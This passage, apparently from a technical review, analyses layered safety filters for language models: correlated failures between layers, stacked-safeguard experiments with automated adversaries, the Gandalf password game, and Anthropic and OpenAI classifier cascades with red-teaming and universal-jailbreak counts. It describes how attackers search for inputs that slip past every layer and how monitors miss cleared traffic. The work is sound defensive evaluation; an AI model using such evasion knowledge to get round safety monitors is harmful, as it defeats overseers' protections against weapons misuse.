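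Pona and colleagues' budget guarantee has the same limitation, since it applies only to traffic with the same mix as the calibration data. An operator can fix this for the budget by calibrating the escalation rate on a sample of ordinary messages, because measuring that rate requires no labels. Choosing the threshold with the best detection still requires labelled harmful examples.

The Gemini test set isn't balanced, but by its published counts more than a third of the prompts are attacks, so a deferral rate of 8% may not hold in production either. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only harmless prompts, but their set has the opposite bias because it includes many prompts written to look harmful. At the same threshold, a first layer would probably send fewer ordinary messages to the second, so the real saving could be larger.

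Benchmark accuracy is also a poor predictor of errors on real traffic. On a balanced test set, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy could mean that either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate is two points higher. With a million messages a day, 0.1% of them harmful, the higher miss rate would let through 20 more harmful messages a day, while the higher false-alarm rate would block about 20,000 more harmless ones.

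### Attacks that stay the same

Cunningham and colleagues tested the cascade on prompts from attackers who had targeted Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about the probes, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. The study therefore measures how well the cascade detects attacks aimed at other models. They call for adaptive testing before anyone relies on such a system, and they warn that cascades in particular may be vulnerable because an attacker may have to fool only the first layer.

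The Gemini researchers tested an attacker that could respond to failure. A language model had up to ten turns to rewrite each of 100 attacks, and after each turn it learned whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Rewriting the attacks this way worked no better than ten separate first attempts. But when the researchers used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

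## Experiments on whether safety layers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model gives a reason to expect that layers will miss the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers have measured such joint failures directly, first in ordinary computer programs and much later in safeguards for language models.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

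In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read a set of radar points and computed 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor.

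Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

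In some pairs, each program would have been almost useless as a second layer for the other. One program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.2. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs but shared no failures with any of the nine Virginia programs, so any of those nine would have caught all its errors.

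About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved both universities, so working at different sites did not prevent programmers from making the same mistakes.

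### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method of running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the students had worked casually and that 200 tests were too few. Avizienis argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. The average failure rate of 0.07% was also far lower than any reported from the critics' own experiments.

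The critics also pointed to a study at UCLA in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Knight and Leveson found that quite different faults often caused failures on the same input. They also found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence.

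A later NASA-led study is the best evidence on whether the result depended on how the students worked. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics favoured. According to the reply, its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-authored the published version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

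Independence is also very hard to confirm when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. The same problem would affect very good filters. If two layers each missed one attack in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same attack once in a million attacks. A test set of 10,000 attacks could not distinguish that rate from one ten times as high.

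### Programs written by language models

Language models have made the experiment easier to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* tested 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from Knight and Leveson's specification, in three programming languages. Using different languages did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle passing through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

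Majority voting among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the gain from voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Five-program votes raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the expected gain. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Safety layers built on different models may therefore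 fail on the same inputs less often than layers built on one model, although this evidence concerns code and not harmful messages.

The 44% doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from similarities between the models. Hard tests also make failures coincide, and the calculation accounts for differences in difficulty between tests of the same problem only by separating ordinary tests from edge cases. An experiment on safeguards has the same problem, because some harmful requests are easier than others to get a model to answer.

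### Seven safeguards and three measures of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate these causes in a study of August 2026. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a token filter, which looks for unusual fragments of text
- a guard model with eight billion parameters
- a probe on activations from the middle of the network
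- a probe on activations from nearer its start
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting wrapper, which runs several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority

The safety layers together form a blocking cascade, but the system prompt and the wrapper change what the model generates instead of giving a verdict. The researchers set the thresholds of the two filters and two probes to block about 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. For each of the 100 harmful requests in the test set, an automated adversary searched for versions that would get a harmful answer.

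The study distinguishes three quantities. *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the tendency for the same harmful requests to get past two safeguards when the adversary can prepare a different prompt for each safeguard. *Prompt-level co-failure* is the tendency for two safeguards to fail on the same prompt, and the correlation identity for joint misses requires this quantity. The *assembled-stack residual* is the share of requests that an adversary gets past all the safeguards running together.

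Suppose an adversary knows ten wordings of a request. Safeguard A misses five of them and safeguard B misses the other five. Both safeguards therefore fail on the request, but none of the ten wordings gets past both. If both also miss an eleventh wording, an adversary who finds it gets past the pair, even though a test on the first ten shows no joint misses.

### Why the comparison needs an undefended model

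The adversary attacked each safeguard separately, and the results were strongly correlated for most pairs of safeguards. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 in the fifteen pairs without the guard model. A reader could easily take this as evidence that the safeguards fail on the same inputs.

To check, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search three times against the model with no safeguards, starting from different random seeds. Any two of these runs also tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. At the measured success rate of 74%, two runs would each succeed on 74 of the 100 requests and have about 67 of those successes in common. If their successes were independent, they would have only about 55 in common.

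No safeguard can have caused the 0.620, so a pair has to exceed it before its correlation says anything about the safeguards. Five of the fifteen pairs did, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.620 themselves ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the confidence interval for a pair was typically about 0.34 wide. No pair was therefore distinguishable from two attacks on an undefended model. (The guard model's six pairs had correlations of 0.11 or less, but it blocked almost everything, which leaves little variation to correlate.)

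Most of the overlap seems to come from the requests themselves. When the researchers adjusted for how often the undefended model answered each request, the average correlation across the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. This doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, because with 100 requests and such wide intervals, the study could easily have missed a moderate shared weakness.

A replication on Llama-2-7B-chat, another model from 2023, was inconclusive because the baseline changed so much between runs. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests. After two runs, the baseline averaged 0.50 and every pair was below it, which seemed to confirm the earlier result. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs were then above it.

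### The same prompts for every safeguard

To measure how often safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each safeguard the same 800 prompts produced by the searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, so the model responded as it would have without them. For safeguards that do block some prompts, a correlation of 1 would normally mean that they miss the same ones.

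The researchers also scored the undefended model on the 800 prompts. Four of the seven safeguards gave nearly the same results as no safeguard. The guard model blocked 786 prompts.

A layer with a high block rate can still add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the results were almost the same with and without it (a correlation of 0.965) because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded, so choosing between the two by block count would have favored the less useful one.

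### Attacking the assembled stack

A simple prediction of the stack's misses is the number of requests that got past every safeguard when the adversary attacked each one separately. For false refusals, the prediction is the number of harmless prompts that at least one safeguard refused. The false refusals in the table come from 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, so ordinary messages should be refused less often.

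| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted | Harmless prompts refused | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – | 8% | – |
| Voting wrapper alone | 65% | – | 20% | – |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | – | 26% | – |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 83% | 60% |

The predictions were too optimistic about both kinds of error. The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with the 60 predicted from its parts, and no safeguard alone had refused the other 23. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the safeguards that alter what the model generates, because together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. In a blocking cascade, overlap among the safeguards' individual false refusals reduces the total. That overlap lowered the prediction from 81% to 60%, but the interactions between safeguards cancelled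 the entire reduction.

The full stack's miss rate doesn't show whether the layers fail on the same inputs, because the guard model stopped nearly everything. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with a predicted 47%. The prediction was also too low on Llama-2, where six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions too, but chance in the search could explain much of it. The prediction counts a request as a miss only if every separate search succeeded, so a single search that fails by chance is enough to count the request as blocked. Two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on about 67% of requests, 7 points fewer than a single run. When the researchers attacked four pairs of safeguards together, the success rates were 7 to 9 points higher than predicted. Chance variation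 between searches would produce about the same gap even if the safeguards had no effect. Whatever the cause, an operator who combines separate attack results in this way is likely to underestimate the misses.

### Average and adversarial miss rates

On a fixed collection of attacks, an operator measures an *average miss rate*, the share of those prompts that get through. An *adversarial miss rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker, with a given number of attempts, finds some version that gets through. If a share $q(r)$ of the wordings of request $r$ pass the filters, and the attacker tries $k$ wordings at random, the two rates are

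$$M_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}[q(R)], \qquad M_{\text{adversarial}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-q(R))^k\big].$$

Filters with the same average miss rate can have very different adversarial miss rates. Suppose one filter misses every wording of 1% of requests and no wording of the others, while a second misses 1% of the wordings of every request. Both have an average miss rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per request, the adversarial miss rate is still 1% for the first filter but 63% for the second.

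In an extreme case, the middle probe on Vicuna blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original form but none of the 300 prompts that the adversary prepared against it.

The guard model seemed much more robust, since it blocked 96% to 98% of prompts in three classes of attack and cut the first adversary's success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different kind of automated adversary, which got past the guard model on 19% of attempts. It had about a thirtieth of the first adversary's search budget, so a larger budget can't explain its higher success rate.

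The researchers note that about 81% of the second adversary's attempts still failed against the guard model. But most of those would have failed anyway, because this adversary succeeded on only 22% of attempts without a safeguard. The guard model therefore reduced its success by roughly an eighth, compared with about 96% for the first adversary. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a separate search. The 3% miss rate applied only to the first adversary, so using it to predict how a stack would perform against the second would have given the wrong result.

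Correlations between layers' misses also depend on how often each input arrives. The models that Eckhardt and Lee and their successors developed average over inputs with fixed frequencies, but an attacker can look for inputs that several layers miss and send only those.

These results come from small, old models, single messages and 100 requests, and the two adversaries represent only some of what attackers might try. The exact rates are therefore unlikely to carry over to current commercial systems. The method is also least informative about layers that almost never fail, which operators would most like to assess, because these layers produce too few failures to correlate.

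### Gandalf: attacks caught by only one defence

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with human attackers, based on an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. About 15,000 players submitted 280,000 prompts in a randomised version that ran for five weeks in 2024. Three of the levels each had one main defence: a check for certain words in the prompt or the reply, a second call to a language model to judge the exchange, or a detailed system prompt telling the model what not to reveal. The final level combined all three and blocked an exchange if any of them did.

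The researchers resubmitted the last prompt of each session to the three single-defence levels. Only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by all three defences. Each defence blocked some prompts that the other two missed, so they did not always fail on the same inputs.

The 14.5% figure probably understates how often the defences agree on an ordinary attack. A session ends when the player finds the password or gives up, so many of the last prompts had just got past one of the game's defences, sometimes one of these three. Prompts that all three would have blocked are more likely to come earlier in a session.

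The final level shows that attacking defences separately is a poor guide to how well they work together. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each of the three defences alone, so each defence, tested separately, had failed against all of these players. Yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of those who played the final level beat it, depending on the version of the game. Some may have lost interest, but finding one prompt that passes all three defences is clearly harder than finding a separate prompt for each.

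This seems to contradict the study of seven safeguards, in which none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The results probably differ because most of those seven safeguards stopped almost no attacks, while each of the three in the game stopped some. The game also covers only password extraction, and its attackers were people playing for fun.

Pfister and colleagues also estimated the effect of ending a session after three blocked attempts. This would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences combined, because the attackers had triggered a defence several times before they succeeded. A limit on attempts reduces the adversarial miss rate without improving any layer's average miss rate, but it can lock out legitimate users whose questions repeatedly look suspicious.

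### Why correlated layers can still be worth stacking

Knight and Leveson's programs failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, and voting still helped. By the figures in their reply, groups of three that decided by majority had an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Independent failures would have brought it down to about 0.00015%. The correlation therefore turned an almost 500-fold improvement into a 17-fold one. (Littlewood and colleagues put the actual gain at about tenfold.)

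A blocking layer's value also depends on how many harmless messages it blocks, and on Vicuna the added false refusals outweighed the small drop in successful attacks. The voting wrapper alone let through 65% of attacks and refused 20% of harmless test prompts. Adding the five other weak safeguards lowered successful attacks to 57% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 82%. Adding all six to the guard model lowered successful attacks from 3% to 2%, a difference well within chance, and raised these refusals from 26% to 83%. The guard model alone let through 19% of the second adversary's attacks, so the other layers would have had more to catch there.

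## Evidence from deployed safety filters: traffic, cost and red-teaming

Operators of live systems can measure how much traffic each layer escalates, how much processing each layer uses and how many requests the system refuses. They can't count misses in the same way, because nobody labels most of the traffic that the filters clear. Most published evidence on misses comes from *red-teaming*, in which people try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have described cascades that screen conversations with their models, and Anthropic has published enough figures to check how much processing its cascades use.

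### Anthropic's first generation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters designed to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the response as the model writes it and stops the response if the score passes a threshold.

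Either classifier can block an exchange, so the system is a blocking cascade and saves almost no processing. The classifiers added 23.7% to the processing needed to run the model.

The study tested human attacks and measured cost on different versions of the system. The red-teamers attacked a prototype, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to \$15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

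The 23.7% figure comes from a later version based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. That version raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, up from 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts that the model alone would not have refused. These tests are weaker evidence than the bounty programme, because people with a financial incentive can keep adapting to a filter.

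### From two classifiers to a probe and a classifier

Further testing showed that separate prompt and response classifiers can miss exchanges that look harmful only when read as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the pair, so they built two clearing cascades to reduce this.

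| System | How it works | Relative processing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Prompt classifier and response classifier, either can block | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier escalates about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Probe escalates about 5.5% to a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

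The refusal rates come from different models and periods. The last one comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on the scores.

#### Checking the costs

In the two-stage cascade, the first layer costs about a third as much per exchange as the second. If the second layer costs 1, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.433,$$

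and the first layer accounts for 0.333 of it, or 77%. This is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The first layer of the production system adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. The expected compute is therefore close to 0.055. Both cascades use a second layer based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the production cascade should reduce compute by a factor of $0.433/0.055 = 7.9$, which matches the reported eightfold reduction.

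Two other reported savings don't follow from the formula alone. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but escalating 10% of traffic explains only a $1/0.433 = 2.3$-fold saving. The rest must come from a newer model and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second layer alone reduced compute threefold. Multiplied by the 2.3-fold saving from escalation, that would make the total about 6.9-fold instead of 5.4-fold. The paper gives no breakdown to explain the difference.

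The table suggests that the update reduced compute by a factor of about 2.3, which is a smaller saving than threefold. Running the second layer on all traffic would take about 64 (27.8 / 0.433, or equally 3.5 / 0.055), compared with 150 for the exchange classifier. A threefold reduction would have brought the figure down to 50.

The production system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier for two reasons. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second layer cuts compute by a factor of 18, and the lighter second layer cuts it by another factor of 2.3. If the last-generation system increases compute by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the production system increases it by about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because the measurements come from different models.

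When the first layer is a probe that uses almost no compute, the operator can reduce compute further only by sending less traffic to the second layer or by choosing a second layer that needs less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* mentions a cascade that does the latter by using probes for every layer, with more complicated formulas in the later ones.

#### What the refusal rates measure

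Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the first study, a nearly eightfold improvement. The improvement over their own implementation of the older design is only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The production system also had a higher refusal rate than the two-stage cascade, although the difference could reflect changes in traffic.

A refusal rate counts correct blocks as well as false alarms, so a system that refuses 0.05% of traffic wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of it. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses 500. The second layer therefore prevents over 99% of the refusals that would result from blocking everything the probe flags.

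Refusal rates can also differ widely between a test set and live traffic. Anthropic set the exchange classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the classifier refused only 0.038% of live traffic.

### How the probe and the classifier share the decision

The probe in the production system has to score a response while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin the same way, ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

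Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe sees the most evidence of harm. They first average the probe's scores over a moving window of 16 tokens. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, its weight in the training loss is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. With their setting of $\tau = 1$, a token scoring 3 has about 400 times the weight of a token scoring −3. The probe can therefore score a harmless beginning as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, any confident prediction of harm gets a large weight, which discourages false alarms.

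On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. That nearly matched the separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and was better than the smaller classifier used as the first layer of the two-stage cascade. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, however. The attacks were also fixed, so an attacker who could adapt to the probe might succeed more often.

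For escalated exchanges, the production system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The scores are log-odds, so a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of harm. Suppose that the probe escalates exchanges scoring above −1 and the system blocks those with a final score above 0. (The actual thresholds are not public.)

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Weighted score | Outcome |
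|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −0.8 | Allowed after escalation |
| B | 4 | −2 | 1.3 | Blocked |
| C | −2 | 6, if it ran | 1.6, if calculated | Allowed by the probe |

The system blocks B even though the classifier alone would have allowed it, because the system still uses the probe's score after escalation. A soft cascade for face detection also uses evidence from earlier stages in later ones. But the system misses C because the classifier never runs on C, however confident it would have been.

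The probe keeps scoring until the response ends, so it can still escalate an exchange that looked harmless at first. It clears the exchange only if the score never reaches the threshold.

Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different errors. On the red-teaming exchanges, their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination did better than either the probe or the classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this experiment on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights worked almost as well. The difference in errors is a disadvantage at the escalation step, because the classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags and so cannot catch harmful ones that the probe misses. A low escalation threshold keeps most of the benefit of combining the scores while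 missing few harmful exchanges in this way.

In the experiments, a probe and classifier together were more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. If escalated exchanges are of average length, this means about 1% of exchanges were escalated. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it uses an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The production rate may be higher because Anthropic chose a more cautious threshold, because live traffic triggers the probe more often, or both.

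### What the red-teaming counts support

Red-teamers tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single method gets answers to more than five of the questions and each answer has at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
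|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The paper gives the counts but not the intervals. The intervals here assume that discoveries are independent rare events and so follow a Poisson distribution. The production system had the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps all the others. If it were as vulnerable as the last-generation system, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two systems would be in the production system.

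The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, and it is weaker than the 4.5% suggests because the three systems were pooled after the results were known. The counts don't support any ranking among the three.

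The most important comparison for cascades is between the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, because it could show whether adding a clearing layer lets more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues describe the two discovery rates as matching. But the counts are only 2 and 5, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from about one-sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's.

Settling such questions would require much larger campaigns. If two systems had true rates of 18.7 and 5.1 per million, red-teamers would have to submit about a million queries to each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, but they submitted 198,000 to the production system.

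Independence is also doubtful, since a person who finds one method can often develop a second from it. The intervals are then too narrow.

#### Changes between the campaigns

The systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the programme before testing the two cascades. It raised the maximum reward to \$35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made red-teamers more effective, so the comparison may understate how much the later systems improved.

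Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. But a classifier that refuses more often brings more users above 5%. This increases the number of queries counted and lowers the reported discovery rate, even if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same.

#### Universal jailbreaks

Red-teamers in the bounty programme found four methods that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. They found one such method for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for either cascade. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

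Red-teamers found none in the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If discoveries happened at a constant rate, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 580 hours. This limit applies to people like those in the programme, and better-equipped attackers might need less time.

None of these discovery rates is a miss rate, because a vulnerability is a method that whoever finds it can reuse or share. A system might miss almost nothing for months and then miss most of the harmful requests from people who have learned a new method.

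### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI described a clearing cascade for biological risks in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software. The first tier is a fast classifier that flags text about biology. A reasoning model then checks whether the flagged text is dangerous enough to block. The monitor covers the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so a harmful conversation can trigger it at several points.

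The first layer therefore looks for a topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a dangerous request, but the second layer then has to check a lot of harmless biology questions. OpenAI reported these results:

| Layer | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
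| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Recall is the share of the target content that the layer finds, or 100% minus its miss rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If a share $s$ of traffic is about biology, the first layer escalates $0.960\,s/0.737$, or about $1.3\,s$, of all traffic. If 2% of messages were about biology, the reasoning model would check about 2.6% of all messages.

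The product of the two recalls, 80%, isn't the recall of the whole cascade, because OpenAI tested the two stages on different kinds of text. It tested the topic classifier on texts resembling live traffic and the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor probably does better on ordinary harmful requests.

The topic classifier's recall is a poor guide to how many dangerous messages it sends to the second layer. Suppose 100,000 messages are about biology and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier with 96% recall misses 4,000 biology messages, which could include all 100 dangerous ones or none of them. It may miss dangerous messages more often than ordinary biology questions, because attackers have a reason to disguise the topic. To measure the cascade's miss rate, a tester has to run both layers on the same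 dangerous messages.

#### Red-teaming the monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025, it reused both layers without retesting them separately. In the largest of its several red-teaming exercises, participants reported 277 successful jailbreaks of the model in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted the jailbreaks into six kinds and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two did not contain harmful answers.

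A filter probably catches or misses jailbreaks of the same kind together, so the 58 jailbreaks are closer to six independent examples than to 58. With six, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true miss rate for such jailbreaks would be about 39%, compared with about 5% if all 58 were independent.

In another exercise, 19 people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through its API. Three of their 46 reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and the monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public details of the safeguards, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. As with Anthropic's two-stage cascade, better-equipped testers found a weakness that other red-teamers had not reported.

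OpenAI argues that developing this jailbreak would have triggered many flags and led to a ban. It also expects that causing severe harm would take many requests over weeks or months. More requests make detection more likely only if the monitor doesn't miss them all for the same reason. If it missed 16.2% of harmful messages independently, three in a row would get past it only 0.4% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, one miss makes further misses much more likely, which is why both companies concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

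#### Changes in 2026

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. It reported that the new safeguards for its most capable version blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cybersecurity activity than those of earlier models. This count doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct, and OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could hinder harmless users. It let these users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This option makes a wrong block less disruptive, so the operator can justify a lower blocking threshold.

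OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first layer that now contains some topic classifiers that run on text and others that run on activations. A message goes to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. The first layer misses a message only if all its classifiers do, so within that layer the misses combine as in a blocking cascade. Because any one flag is enough, the escalation rate is higher.

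OpenAI also trains the model's own biology refusals separately from the classifiers, to make their failures less correlated.

In higher-risk uses, Astra's activation classifiers can also pause a response before the user sees the rest. A separate check then either blocks the response or lets it continue. Only users whose responses trigger the classifiers wait for this check.

SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the safeguarded model on biology requests. The model failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't isolate the effect of the new first layer.

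OpenAI also told outside red-teamers which part of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could search each layer for weaknesses. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and the company added protections against them. These results can't be turned into discovery rates like Anthropic's without the number of attempts.

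### Estimating misses in cleared traffic

Operators can rarely tell from live traffic how many harmful messages a cascade has let through. In Anthropic's production system, 94.5% of exchanges never reach the second layer. If the first-layer probe started to miss a new kind of attack, the escalation rate, refusal rate and compute use might all stay the same or fall.

The refusal rate can occasionally rule out a low miss rate. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, a system that refused 0.05% of traffic would miss at least half of the harmful requests. But dangerous weapons requests are probably much rarer than 0.1% of traffic. If they make up less than 0.05%, a 0.05% refusal rate is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 100%.

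An operator can estimate misses by having reviewers label a random sample of allowed messages. Let $N$ be the number of allowed messages, $r$ the share of the sample that is harmful, and $K$ the number of harmful messages that the system blocked. The estimated miss rate is

$$M = \frac{rN}{rN + K}.$$

Estimating $K$ is fairly easy, because the system blocks few messages and reviewers can check many of them. Estimating $r$ takes far more work. In the clearing cascade described at the start, 271 of the roughly one million allowed messages are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,700 messages on average to find one.

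The number of labels needed depends on the base rate multiplied by the miss rate. An operator who finds about 25 misses can estimate the total number of misses to within roughly 40% either way. Ruling out a higher miss rate takes fewer labels, provided that none of the sampled messages is harmful.

| Base rate | Miss rate | Labels to find about 25 misses | Labels to rule out a higher miss rate, if all are harmless |
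|---|---|---|---|
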